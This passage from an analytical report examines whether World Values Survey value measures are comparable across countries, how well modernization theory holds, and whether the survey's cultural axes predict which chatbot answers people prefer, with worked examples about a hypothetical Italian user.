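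Sokolov then compared countries instead of zones, with a permitted variance of 0.05. Pro-choice values passed in four of the six waves. In Wave 6 the two measures of fit disagreed, and in Wave 4 both indicated failure. The countries that fit poorly in these two waves, such as Algeria, Pakistan and Jordan, all had Muslim majorities, and the question on homosexuality was usually only weakly related to the other two questions there. Country averages from the approximate model correlated at about 0.9 with simple averages of the answers in most of the waves he compared, and at 0.82 in Wave 4.

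The evidence that pro-choice values are comparable is decent but not conclusive. Sokolov reports that his conclusions held with permitted variances of 0.01 to 0.03, depending on the survey wave. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* cites later simulations in which accurate rankings required a variance of 0.01 or less, so some of Sokolov's waves would miss the newer standard.

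The result is also a problem for the cultural map. Its ten questions include one on abortion and one on homosexuality, but abortion counts towards the traditional axis and homosexuality towards the survival axis. The map therefore separates two questions that seem to measure the same thing in many countries, and combines each with questions that have much weaker support.

### Is Schwartz's questionnaire more comparable?

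According to Sokolov, methodologists found that Schwartz's 21 portraits in the European Social Survey were not invariant either. Schwartz then wrote a refined questionnaire, and later analyses found approximate invariance across European countries. Sokolov cites this as an example of what researchers should do when a measure fails.

The comparison slightly favors Schwartz, because European countries are more alike than the countries in the WVS and pro-choice values also pass the approximate test. But after revision, his whole set of values was reasonably comparable across countries, while only three of Welzel's twelve questions were. The WVS is less free to reword its questions, because new wording would break the comparison with earlier waves.

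The European Social Survey uses only 21 portraits to measure ten values, so most values have just two. Rudnev notes that covering all ten values with so few portraits made each scale less reliable. Two portraits may be enough to estimate a country's average, but they leave a lot of noise in one person's score.

### The dispute over closed scales

Welzel and Inglehart argued in 2016 that country averages can be valid even if answers hardly correlate among individuals. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) added that the tests themselves are misleading. Critics take differences in loadings as a sign that people in different countries understand the questions differently. Welzel and colleagues argue that a main cause is mathematical, because closed answer scales produce such differences when countries have very different averages.

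Suppose that 2 percent of people in one country find homosexuality justifiable and 30 percent find divorce justifiable. The correlation between the two answers is highest if everyone in the 2 percent is also in the 30 percent. The covariance is then 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.014, and the standard deviations are √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 and √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.458, so

highest possible correlation = 0.014 / (0.14 × 0.458) ≈ 0.22

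If the shares in another country are 40 and 50 percent, the correlation can reach 0.82. The questions could seem to measure one trait in the second country and seem almost unrelated in the first, even if everyone in both countries understood them the same way. Welzel concludes in *Measurement Equivalence?* that the coherence of an index within countries is not comparable between countries.

Two replies appeared in the same journal in 2023. In one, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) argue that factor analysis does not have to use the raw correlations, because there are versions for ordered answers. These versions assume that each person has a continuous attitude and says yes once it passes a threshold. In the example, the threshold would be about 2.05 standard deviations above the country's average for homosexuality and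 about 0.52 above it for divorce. The method then estimates the correlation between the underlying attitudes, which can be close to 1 even though the correlation between the answers cannot exceed 0.22.

This solves the problem in principle, but the estimates can be imprecise. In a sample of 1,200, only 24 people would find homosexuality justifiable. About 14 of them should also accept divorce if the underlying attitudes correlate at 0.3, and about 19 if they correlate at 0.5. A difference of five people is weak evidence for choosing between those two correlations.

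Welzel and colleagues want to validate their measures by checking that country scores relate to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues also object to this, pointing out that such relations are informative only if the scores are comparable. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, concede that a narrow use of the standard test can mislead, but show with simulations and with WVS data on pro-choice values that a biased measure can still have the expected relations.

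In their rejoinder *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) offer a mathematical proof that different averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They conclude that a failed invariance test can't show whether people understand the questions differently. They also maintain that these failures don't affect how well emancipative values predict other things across countries.

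The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't refute Sokolov's results for the whole index. His test treated nine of the twelve questions as ordered categories, as Meuleman and colleagues recommend, and the index still failed it. He also found that the pattern of loadings differed among the three zones that contain the most developed Western countries, where the averages should be closer together.

For pro-choice values, Welzel and colleagues may have a better case. Sokolov's software could only treat answers on the ten-point scales as continuous and normally distributed, but in many countries they cluster at "never justifiable" (1). He attributes the weak loading of homosexuality in some Muslim countries to religion, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances. That is plausible, but if nearly everyone answers 1, we would expect a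 weak loading anyway. Repeating the analysis with a method for ordered answers could help separate the two explanations.

### Does an index need invariance?

Meuleman and colleagues' remaining objection is that Welzel and colleagues don't justify treating values as an index rather than as a trait that causes the answers. If the twelve answers make up the total, as a flat and shares make up a family's wealth, they can correlate differently in different countries without the measure being defective. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* accepts this reasoning for a WVS measure of people's misunderstandings of democracy, such as the belief that military rule can be an essential part of it. The measure fails configural invariance, but the article defends it as an index on the basis of its relations with other variables.

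Sokolov doubts that emancipative values are an index in this sense. Suppose the next wave of the WVS left out the questions on gender equality. If emancipative values were just the sum of twelve answers, researchers could no longer measure them, just as nobody could calculate a family's wealth without knowing what its flat is worth. Sokolov expects that researchers could still estimate countries' scores fairly well from the remaining questions, which makes sense only if the answers reflect something in common.

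He also shows that the parts of the index are poor substitutes for one another. In Wave 6, the whole index correlates at 0.83 across countries with a measure of effective democracy. Pro-choice values alone correlate at 0.81 and gender equality at 0.73, but voice and autonomy only at 0.58 and 0.57. When he used voice and pro-choice values together to predict democracy, voice made no significant difference. Two countries with the same total would therefore have different prospects for democracy, depending on whether they got it from accepting divorce or from valuing free speech. Welzel's own standard is that equal totals should have equal consequences, so this counts against adding the answers up. The evidence covers only about 60 countries and one outcome.

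Calling a measure an index also doesn't make it comparable across countries. Household wealth is an index whose parts, such as flats and shares, aren't expected to correlate. Its totals still aren't comparable if one country's survey records the full value of homes and another's subtracts the mortgage. Sokolov argues more generally that researchers have to test whether an index works equally well across countries.

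### Can researchers rank countries without invariance?

Averaging removes random error but not differences in intercepts. Sokolov imagines two countries with the same true average attitude, 3.5 on a four-point scale. If people in the first country prefer extreme answers and people in the second avoid them, the measured averages could be near 4 in the first and near 3 in the second. He adds that differences in answering habits are often smaller in practice.

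Besides random error and real differences between people, such biases could also make answers correlate more strongly between countries than between individuals. In a simulation by Sokolov, two attitudes correlated at 0.25 among individuals. After he gave each country a small bias that affected both attitudes in a similar way, the country averages correlated at 0.55.

But the simulation exaggerates the effect. Sokolov assigned people to countries at random, so the true country averages were almost identical, and even tiny biases could outweigh the differences between them. The biases had a standard deviation of 0.04. If the true averages had a standard deviation of 0.35, as they do when 12 percent of the variance lies between countries, the same biases would raise the correlation from 0.25 to at most 0.26. Real biases may be larger. In the one case Sokolov could check with real data, the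 correlation between pro-choice values and willingness to fight for one's country weakened from −0.50 to −0.44 after he corrected for measurement error.

*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that invariance is rarely the right requirement for comparing societies. Its example is a scale of eight statements about whether a country's social system is fair, with answers from 30 countries. The scale fails the usual tests of invariance, and it fits worst in countries where nearly everyone thinks the system is unfair, such as Lebanon and Serbia. Adjusting the country averages with a statistical method called alignment reduced their standard deviation from 0.70 to 0.14, which removed most of the differences the researchers wanted to explain. The adjustment also weakened the averages' correlation with the quality of a country's government, which had been 0.60.

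The example shows that a correction can do harm. The overwhelming consensus that the system is unfair is a fact about Lebanon, and a researcher should not adjust it away. The unadjusted averages may still be wrong, though. Fischer and colleagues warn that biased scores can also have the expected correlations, and most of the national samples consisted largely of students.

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested how much difference the correction makes in practice, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 countries over all eleven rounds of the European Social Survey. Three questions measured trust in other people. One of them, whether most people can be trusted, is also one of the ten questions on the cultural map. Another three measured trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system. Scalar invariance failed across countries for both kinds of trust. But countries'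 simple averages correlated at more than 0.98 with scores from the alignment method, and averages from a single question correlated nearly as strongly.

Bratt concludes that simple averages can be good enough for describing countries, depending on the data. He warns that they make the results look more certain than they are, because countries' confidence intervals overlapped less than with the alignment method. His result may not apply to the cultural map, because his three questions are all about trust, while the map combines questions as different as trusting people and signing a petition. Europe also has a narrower range of languages and circumstances than the countries the WVS covers.

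Bratt also checked whether an invariance test would detect a problem in a case where he expected the answers not to be comparable. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in Round 10 let people fill in the questionnaire themselves, while the others kept their interviewers. People may report less trust when no interviewer is there to impress. He concludes that passing the test does not guarantee comparable answers. This fits the blind spot described earlier, since the absence of an interviewer could lower all the trust answers together.

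### What does a score for one user need?

Some of the critics' best arguments against invariance testing apply only to comparisons between societies. *The Mismeasure of Culture* traces invariance testing to worries about fairness in high-stakes selection, such as when employers or universities use test scores to choose between applicants, and argues that these worries are mostly irrelevant to comparing societies. But a developer who scores Caterina is measuring an individual, who gets worse advice if the score is wrong. The worry about fairness therefore still applies, although the stakes are lower than in an entrance exam.

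How much invariance the developer needs depends on what they compare her with. If they only compare her with other Italians, the intercept cancels out:

Caterina's answer − neighbour's answer = loading × (Caterina's trait − neighbour's trait) + difference in error

If Caterina is compared only with other Italians, the comparison can hold even if the questions fail every test of equivalence between Italy and Vietnam. The questions still have to measure one trait among Italians, and they have to work the same way for different groups, such as young and old or northerners and southerners. Caterina also has to answer under similar conditions. Most WVS respondents speak to an interviewer in their home, while she would be typing to a chatbot. If people admit distrust more readily without an interviewer, she could look more distrustful than other Italians only because she typed her answers.

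Many developers would want to learn a rule from users everywhere, not just in Italy. Suppose an assistant learns that people who score above 0 on traditional views of motherhood like it to bring up family duties. Linh's true position is −0.5, but the higher Vietnamese intercept raises her score to 0.33, so the assistant would bring up duties that she doesn't want to hear about. Applying one cut-off to everyone requires scalar invariance. The developer could avoid this requirement by learning a separate rule for each country, but would then need data on users' preferences from each one.

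A bias that barely affects a country's average can still seriously misrepresent one person. Sokolov imagines a woman in a mostly Muslim country who privately thinks that homosexuality can be justified but, under social pressure, tells the interviewer that it never can. He argues that her answer hardly distorts the national average, which is low anyway. But an assistant that relied on her answer would assume the opposite of what she believes. Comparing loadings and intercepts between countries would not reveal the error, because her answer looks the same as those of neighbours who mean it.

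Even a perfectly invariant score can be too vague for one person. Cronbach's alpha for emancipative values, Sokolov notes, is no higher than 0.65 in any country. If we treat this as the score's reliability, the standard error for one person is

√(1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.59 standard deviations

If Caterina's score is average for Italy, the 95 percent interval around it extends about 1.2 standard deviations in each direction, a range that includes roughly three quarters of Italians. The three questions on trust in other people have a reliability above 0.76 in the pooled European data, but Bratt found less than 0.60 in France. The close match he found between simple averages and corrected scores comes from averaging over a thousand or more people per country, so it doesn't make one person's score more precise.

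Developers can correct for some answering habits without an invariance test. For Schwartz's portraits, the German social science institute GESIS recommends subtracting a person's average rating over all the portraits from their rating of each value. Suppose Caterina rates security 5 and independence 4, with an average of 4.2 over all the portraits, while Linh gives every portrait one point less. Both women then score 0.8 for security and −0.2 for independence. The correction can't fix a badly translated portrait, and it removes any real difference in how much the two women care about values in general. That difference hardly matters for Caterina's decision about the job in Rotterdam, because she has to weigh her own security against her own independence.

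## Do the survey axes depend on modernization theory, and does the theory hold?

Even if a given score meant the same thing in Italy as in Vietnam, a developer would still have to decide what a high score implies about Caterina. Inglehart and Welzel base their answer on modernization theory, which they revised to account for a country's history as well as its economy.

### What does the theory claim?

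Inglehart's *After Postmaterialism* (2016) restates the two hypotheses behind his work since 1977. According to the scarcity hypothesis, almost everyone wants freedom and autonomy, but people give priority to their most pressing needs. Those who lack food or safety put these first, while prosperous people care more about belonging, esteem and intellectual satisfaction. According to the socialization hypothesis, people's basic values largely reflect the conditions they grew up in and change little in adulthood. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. If Caterina's grandmother grew up hungry during the war, she should still put security first after decades of comfort, while Caterina should care more about choosing her own life.

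When workers move from farms to factories, a society's values tend to shift from traditional to secular-rational. When workers later move to office and service jobs, and most people can take survival for granted, the society's values tend to shift from survival to self-expression.

A society's history also has a lasting effect on its values. Societies with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Islamic or Confucian past keep distinctive values even if few people still attend services. Decades of communist rule left countries more secular, but also more concerned with survival, than their income would predict. English-speaking countries are more traditional than other countries at their level of development.

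### How well does it predict where countries fall?

In their 2005 book, Inglehart and Welzel calculated how much of the variation between countries they could explain with economic factors (income per head and the share of workers in industry), with cultural heritage, and with both. The last three rows of the table follow from the first three by subtraction.

| Share of variance explained | Traditional vs secular-rational | Survival vs self-expression |
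|---|---|---|
| Economic factors alone | 33% | 76% |
| Cultural heritage alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both together | 76% | 79% |
| What only economic factors explain | 20% | 26% |
| What only heritage explains | 43% | 3% |
| What either could explain | 13% | 50% |

Economic development and cultural heritage overlap heavily as explanations for the differences between countries, because the Protestant and English-speaking countries are also rich. Inglehart and Welzel divide the overlap equally between the two, which credits economic factors with 27 percent of the differences on the traditional axis and 51 percent on the self-expression axis. They admit that this division is very crude. Depending on how the overlap is divided, development could account for anywhere from 26 to 76 percent of the differences on self-expression. On the traditional axis, heritage matters more than development.

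They also tested whether the theory could predict a country's position. Their formula for each axis used income per head five years earlier, the share of workers in industry or services, the number of years under communist rule, and a constant for the country's cultural zone. For the 64 societies surveyed between 1999 and 2001, the predictions missed by about 0.36 on average, on a map that runs from roughly −2 to 2. For example, Italy's predicted score for self-expression was 0.53 and its actual score was 0.93. For the twelve societies surveyed for the first time, the average miss was 0.34, compared with 0.99 from guessing the world average. The formula did badly on Vietnam, one of the twelve, predicting −0.88 for self-expression when the survey found 0.27.

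These predictions are only partly out-of-sample, though Inglehart and Welzel call them genuinely so. The zone constants came from earlier surveys, but the weights on income and the other factors seem to come from a regression on the same 1999–2001 scores that the formulas then "predict". The predictions also depend heavily on the constants. Each constant measures how far a zone's countries had previously strayed from what economics and communist rule would suggest, so the formulas succeed partly by assuming that Jordan will resemble the Islamic societies already surveyed. This is stronger evidence that heritage lasts than that development changes values.

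The real test was a set of forecasts that Inglehart and Welzel published in advance for 122 countries that might take part in the 2005–2006 round. Almost half of these countries had never been surveyed. Some forecasts were bold, such as that communist rule would have made Cuba considerably more secular than most of Latin America. Others concerned questions that are not on the map. They expected 32 percent of Italians to call religion very important, and 22 percent to say that men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce. In trials on the previous round, such forecasts were off by about 10 percentage points, compared with just over 30 for random numbers. For countries with earlier surveys, the forecasts mostly extended the country's own past scores, so only the forecasts for newly surveyed countries could really test the theory.

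### Does development move every country the same way?

In *Theory and Method in the Comparative Study of Values* (2002), the sociologist Max Haller objected that Inglehart's theory assumed a single path of development, though Inglehart repeatedly denied it. Haller's main counterexamples come from Inglehart's own map, where Bangladesh and the United States are both traditional and Estonia and Sweden are both secular. He argues that wealth therefore can't explain why some countries are traditional and others secular. Haller thinks institutions explain religion better. Where a welfare state provides schooling, care and security, people need churches less. In poor countries with weak states, congregations offer practical help that nobody else provides. In the United States they have long helped immigrants find a place in society, so on this account the country is no longer an exception.

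Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 version of the theory answers part of Haller's objection by dividing modernization into two phases and giving heritage a lasting role. But they also write that heritage does not predict "the amount or direction of change". In their account, countries start from different places on the map and all move toward the same corner as their people become secure. Haller's objection still applies to that shared destination.

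A country can also move backwards. As Inglehart reports it, the sociologist Robert Brym argued that Russia and China had grown rapidly without becoming postmaterialist, and that postmaterialism had recently declined in the United States. Inglehart replied that Brym had misread the theory, because values depend on how secure people felt while growing up, which recent growth cannot change. In constant dollars, Russian income per head fell from $5,883 in 1989 to $3,282 in 1998, and by 2015 it was only 10 percent above the 1989 level. Crime and inequality had risen in the meantime, and male life expectancy had dropped. Most Chinese adults had grown up close to subsistence, and some remembered a famine that killed at least 30 million people. In the United States, nearly all the gains from growth had gone to the richest one percent, so the theory predicted a slight retreat from postmaterialism.

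Inglehart is right about what the theory implies, and across countries postmaterialism correlates with income per head at about 0.65. But his reply shows how hard the theory is to refute. How secure people feel depends on income, welfare, inequality, violence and disease, so when values move against the theory's prediction, a defender can usually find something that made people less secure. A fairer test would measure security first and then predict values. China could provide one, since people who grew up there in the 1990s and 2000s should be clearly more postmaterialist than their parents if they felt much safer as children.

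### Is some of the shift an artefact of the questions?

Much of the evidence for changing values comes from the question about national goals, which is also the map question most closely tied to the survival axis. To count as a materialist, a respondent has to choose both order and fighting rising prices. The question has no option for unemployment. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the early 1980s, people had less reason to choose fighting rising prices, and anyone who stopped choosing it no longer counted as a materialist.

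Clarke, Kornberg and colleagues (1999), in *The Effect of Economic Priorities on the Measurement of Value Change*, tested this in Canada in 1996, when inflation was 1.6 percent and unemployment 9.7 percent. They randomly gave about half of some 1,400 respondents the standard list and the rest a list that replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs".

| | Standard list | List with jobs |
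|---|---|---|
| Chose prices or jobs as the most important goal | 15% | 52% |
| Materialist | 25% | 38% |
| Postmaterialist | 17% | 11% |

Changing one survey item raised the share of materialists by half. Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and concluded that much of the shift recorded since the early 1980s was a measurement artefact.

The same could happen to Caterina. If she cares most about order and jobs, she might choose order and free speech from the standard list and score 2, the mixed category. With jobs on the list, she would score 1 and count as a materialist, even though her values were the same.

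An earlier version of the criticism was that postmaterialism seemed to increase with unemployment, the opposite of what the scarcity hypothesis predicts. In response, Abramson, Ellis and Inglehart found in 1997 that this link disappeared once they controlled for a steady trend over time, which they took to represent generational replacement. Clarke and colleagues object that the trend could equally represent falling inflation and rising unemployment over the same period.

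Differences between generations are better evidence for Inglehart, because young and old people face the same prices when they answer the same survey. In 1970, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by four to one in six Western European countries, and the generation that had grown up after the war was much less materialist than its elders. By 2006, postmaterialists slightly outnumbered materialists. The generations became more or less materialist together as conditions changed, but Inglehart attributes most of the long-term shift to younger generations replacing older ones. The Canadian experiment suggests that the size of the shift depends on which economic worry the list includes, but it doesn't refute his explanation.

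It is also unclear how much the answers reveal about individuals. Davis and Davenport (1999), in *Assessing the Validity of the Postmaterialism Index*, point out that the totals could look like a scale running from materialist to postmaterialist even if each person answered at random. If people picked two of the four goals at random, a sixth would be materialist, a sixth postmaterialist and two thirds mixed. The Canadians given the standard list were 25 percent materialist, 17 percent postmaterialist and 58 percent mixed, which is not very far from the random result. Inglehart and Abramson (1999), in *Measuring Postmaterialism*, reply that Davis and Davenport make unwarranted assumptions about how first and second choices should be related, and that the index predicts other attitudes well. They have a point about the choices, because picking one goal leaves fewer to pick from, which makes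 consistent people look less consistent.

### Do self-expression values bring democracy?

Modernization theory also tries to explain democracy. *Democracy as Human Empowerment* (Welzel and Inglehart, 2008) argues that effective democracy comes about because ordinary people become more able and more willing to demand it. If so, the self-expression end of the axis matters for more than describing differences between countries.

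Dahlum and Knutsen (2015), in *Democracy by Demand?*, found no support for the claim that self-expression values lead to democracy. Countries where these values are stronger are more democratic, but the countries where they grew most between the early 1990s and the early 2000s did not become more democratic. The correlation between changes in values and changes in democracy was slightly negative, at −0.25. South Africa, Taiwan and Slovakia became considerably more democratic without a change in values, while values changed in Jordan and Russia without democratization.

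Dahlum and Knutsen then followed countries over time, using statistical models that allow for lasting differences between countries and for the possibility that democracy shapes values. Self-expression values did not make countries more likely to become democratic or to stay democratic. Experience with democracy seemed to strengthen the values. Their example is West Germany, where the Allies imposed democracy after the war. In 1959–60, only 19 percent of people there thought that most people can be trusted. By 2013, 45 percent of Germans did.

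Welzel, Inglehart and Kruse (2016), in *Pitfalls in the Study of Democratization*, replied that such models test for the wrong pattern. They compared democratization to an earthquake, in which values rise slowly while the regime stays the same, and the tension between them grows until the regime suddenly collapses. Values and democracy would then seldom change in the same years, even if values caused democracy. Dahlum and Knutsen (2016), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, again discussed what data on countries over time can show.

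The earthquake model can explain why the changes don't coincide. It is less able to explain the finding that autocracies with stronger self-expression values were no more likely to democratize, because the tension should have been greatest in those countries. If Dahlum and Knutsen are right, political institutions cause part of the distance between Italy and Jordan on the map, and that part would be a poor guide to what Jordanians would want under different institutions.

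### Do language models represent countries as changing?

If values change, a model that has learned only a country's present position will go out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested this in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*. They asked four models how people in 40 countries would answer the ten map questions, with and without naming a year, and compared the results with four waves of the WVS from about 1999 to 2023. On their own scale, the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map.

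| Model | Distance from the latest survey, no year named | Average lag, in years | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% |

The last column gives the median for the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction. The lag is the time between a country's latest survey and the survey closest to the model's answer. This measure exaggerates how outdated the models are, because no later survey exists and errors can therefore only count as lag. Picking one of a country's three surveys at random would give an average lag of one survey. Claude's average lag was 0.97 surveys and Gemini's was 0.67. Still, averaged over countries, all four models' answers were closest to the most recent survey, so they are fairly current.

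The models are worse at reproducing change over time. Naming the year of the latest survey hardly changed their answers. To test whether the models' answers reflected when a country had changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's movements among the periods between surveys. If a model correctly places most of a country's change after 2012, for example, its movements should match the real ones better in their original order than in a shuffled one. Only Gemini passed every version of the test. Qwen, which captured the most movement, showed no evidence of getting the timing right.

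Six countries, including Japan, India and Jordan, reversed direction. Of the 24 pairings of a model with one of these countries, seven showed a sharp turn at the right time, and only four of those also covered at least half the real distance. The models also overstated how far the four most stable countries moved. They seem to reproduce the general drift towards secular and self-expression values better than the changes in particular countries.

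The surveys give the theory mixed support. Nearly every country drifted in the direction the theory predicts for societies that are becoming more secure. But only ten of the 40 clearly kept moving in one direction, and for half the countries the path was too uncertain to classify. Countries that reversed direction could still fit the theory if their people had become less secure, but the study didn't measure that.

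An outdated national average would be a fairly minor problem for Caterina. If a country drifts by 0.2 units in a decade, a model that is seven years behind is off by 0.14. Individuals differ by much more on a scale like this one. If answers to different questions have a correlation of 0.24, as estimated earlier, the average of five standardised answers has a standard deviation of √((1 + 4 × 0.24) / 5), or about 0.63.

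### What is left without the theory?

The correlations don't depend on modernization theory. In countries where God is important to people, national pride also tends to be higher, and rich countries tend to score higher on self-expression. A developer who only wants a model's answers to match Italians' survey answers doesn't need the theory either.

The names of the poles do depend on modernization theory, and Haller proposed different ones for the same questions. He would call the traditional axis religious versus non-religious, because it is mostly about religion. He considers the self-expression axis a jumble, since happiness and trust are not values, and thinks "civic sense" would be a better name. He also doubts that national pride belongs on the traditional axis. In a 1995 survey that asked about ten kinds of pride, pride in the economy rose with national income, and pride in social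 security was highest in developed welfare states. If Caterina is proud of Italy because of its public hospitals, her pride still counts as a traditional value on the map.

Inglehart and Welzel can reply that each axis also predicts answers to dozens of other questions, which an arbitrary mix of questions would not do. That shows that the answers are correlated across countries, but not what the axes should be called. Haller adds that a distinction that separates countries can mean nothing to the people in them. In the 1995 survey, countries differed in whether they defined the nation by citizenship and laws or by language, religion and birth, but individuals who stressed one tended to stress the other too. Welzel and Inglehart accept that patterns across countries and among individuals can differ in this way.

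The direction of the axes is also a matter of interpretation. Inglehart and Welzel expect rich societies to move towards "the positive pole of both dimensions", meaning the secular-rational and self-expression ends. But the axes would fit the answers just as well if we multiplied every score by −1, so only the theory makes one end look more developed. Tao and colleagues found that GPT models leaned towards self-expression. This puts the models closer to Finland than to Jordan, but we would need the theory to say that they are ahead of most countries.

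A developer who trains a model towards a pole therefore relies on more than a set of correlations. Suppose the developer rewards whichever of two draft answers to Caterina is further from survival values. The first suggests that she find out whether Rotterdam offers a permanent contract before she gives up her own. The second encourages her to follow her ambitions. A judge who knows only the names of the poles will probably prefer the second. A judge who uses Haller's label would have no reason to prefer either, since neither has much to do with civic sense. The same is true of a judge who looks at the five questions on the axis, because none is about jobs or ambition.

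The model would also learn to treat her caution as a sign of scarcity. Under the scarcity hypothesis, people who put security first do so because they lack it and would care more about autonomy if they felt safe. That may explain why Italy differs from Moldova. But Caterina already has a secure job, and she may want to keep it because her parents are getting old. A model trained towards the secular-rational pole might also treat her religious reasons as something that development will remove, although the United States became rich and stayed religious.

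## Do the survey axes predict which AI responses people prefer?

A developer could score Caterina accurately and interpret the score sensibly, yet still not know which of two answers about Rotterdam she would prefer. Researchers have to show people actual responses to find out whether the axes predict such choices. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) showed responses to 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Most of the team worked at Meta, and the project also produced the Community Alignment dataset. They point out that earlier work mostly substituted social science surveys for people's preferences, although the surveys contain no questions about chatbots.

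### Turning the axes into chatbot answers

The researchers chose four candidate values to test from the WVS and other literature: the two Inglehart-Welzel axes, Hofstede's individualism versus collectivism, and views on gender roles and the family. They then recruited about 200 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through Remesh, a platform where participants can write their own answers and vote on other people's. Each participant judged ready-made responses to ten prompts and could describe a better one if none appealed. For four more prompts, participants wrote the response they would like to get. The researchers coded these texts by the values they expressed and found that the two Inglehart-Welzel axes best distinguished what people wanted.

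This is mild evidence for the axes, because participants could have brought up entirely different values. But the samples were small and unrepresentative, and the ready-made responses may have influenced what sort of differences people thought about. The coders also had the four candidates in mind. Zhang and colleagues concede that they may have missed important values.

For the main study, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each country, matched to the population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, writing help or a summary of a novel. They assigned 18 prompts to the traditional axis, 24 to the survival axis and the rest to the other two candidates. Meta's model Llama 3.3 then produced short answers reflecting different perspectives on the assigned dimension,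 and the researchers picked one for each pole and a "balanced" one. The fourth answer was Llama's default, given without any mention of values. Each participant saw 20 random prompts in their own language and chose a favourite from the four answers to each.

| Prompt | Traditional or survival answer | Secular-rational or self-expression answer |
|---|---|---|
| Help me talk to my mom | She deserves obedience and gratitude, so don't be confrontational | Treat it as a problem, gather information and compare solutions |
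| How did mitochondria get into human cells? | A divine hand guided a sacred union | Early cells engulfed bacteria, which evolved into organelles |
| Plan three days in New York | Famous landmarks, well-known restaurants, no unfamiliar neighbourhoods | Art museums, underground music, trendy neighbourhoods |
| I need some keyboard shortcuts | Learn Ctrl+S, Ctrl+P and Ctrl+F | What kind of workflow do you want to create? |

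The first prompt is somewhat related to the survey, which asks about obedience and respect for authority. The third is hardly related, since none of the ten map questions is about nightlife or risk on holiday. Llama received only the dimension's name, so its answers reflect whatever it associates with words like "survival".

A participant gets 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one. Their score on an axis is the average, and in the main analysis Zhang and colleagues leave out prompts where the person preferred the default. Suppose Caterina sees eight prompts on the survival axis and picks the default four times, the self-expression answer twice, and the balanced and survival answers once each. Her score is the average over the other four prompts, (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4, or about 0.63.

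### Did countries want different answers?

The scores had similar distributions in all five countries. The axes did not explain differences between countries on these prompts, although Inglehart and Welzel designed them for that purpose. India and France are far apart on the cultural map, but Indians and French people chose similar mixtures of answers.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the prompts were too ordinary and unpolitical. The survey covers God, abortion and national pride, while their participants chose between travel plans. They conclude that researchers should collect new human judgements instead of "assuming that social science surveys can be directly applied" to common uses of chatbots.

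Research on how values affect behaviour makes this explanation plausible. According to work summarised in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), values influence a choice when something activates them, and the values active at that moment predict the choice best. A devout person who wants keyboard shortcuts has little reason to think about religion, but someone in mourning might. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with a user who says they are struggling with a loss and might want a reply that affirms their faith or a secular one. That prompt isn't among the 42 they wrote for the two axes, and countries could well differ on it. Caterina's question involves her parents and a secure job, so it is closer to the values in the survey than most of the 60 prompts are.

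Small samples don't explain the lack of a difference. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the average of 3,000 people is typically off by less than 0.005. Values could still matter on a few prompts and disappear in the average. If values decided only one choice in five, and two countries differed by 0.2 on those choices, their overall averages would differ by 0.04.

Leaving out the default may also have made the countries look more alike. Americans preferred it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53 percent, French people 51 percent, Brazilians 45 percent and Indians 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices because the default usually leaned towards the secular-rational or self-expression pole, so that pole often had two of the four answers. That is a fair reason, but it removes a large national difference. Suppose the default always counted as 1 and people's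 other choices averaged 0.5:

United States: 0.61 × 1 + 0.39 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81

India: 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68

The gap of 0.13 might have nothing to do with values. For example, Americans may be more used to the way chatbots write, and half of the Indian participants read the answers in a Hindi translation. But we can't rule out that values explain some of the gap.

In every country, people picked the default answer more often than the 25 percent expected by chance. In the United States, the three answers written to express a position on a value dimension got about 13 percent each. For most everyday requests, people seem to prefer a plain answer to one with a value worked into it.

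### Did people within a country differ?

Zhang and colleagues found what they call substantial heterogeneity within every country. Most people scored near "balanced", but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants formed by the two axes. If this variation reflects people's values, the axes distinguish users even where they don't distinguish countries, which matters a good deal for individual-score substitution.

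But we would also see different scores if everyone had chosen at random. A random choice among answers worth 0, 0.5 and 1 has a standard deviation of

√[((0 − 0.5)² + (0.5 − 0.5)² + (1 − 0.5)²) / 3] ≈ 0.41

and the average of n such choices has a standard deviation of 0.41 / √n. Since each participant saw a third of the prompts, they saw about six on the traditional axis and eight on the survival axis, or seven on average. Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time, which leaves 7 × 0.39, or about 2.7 scored choices per axis. Chance alone then gives a spread of 0.41 / √2.7, or about 0.25, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1.

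| Country | Chose the default | Scored choices per axis | Spread from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| Italy | 53% | 3.3 | 0.23 |
| France | 51% | 3.4 | 0.22 |
| Brazil | 45% | 3.9 | 0.21 |
| India | 35% | 4.6 | 0.19 |

These figures assume that people chose the default equally often on all kinds of prompts. The figures are slightly too low because some people had only one or two scored choices, which makes their scores vary more.

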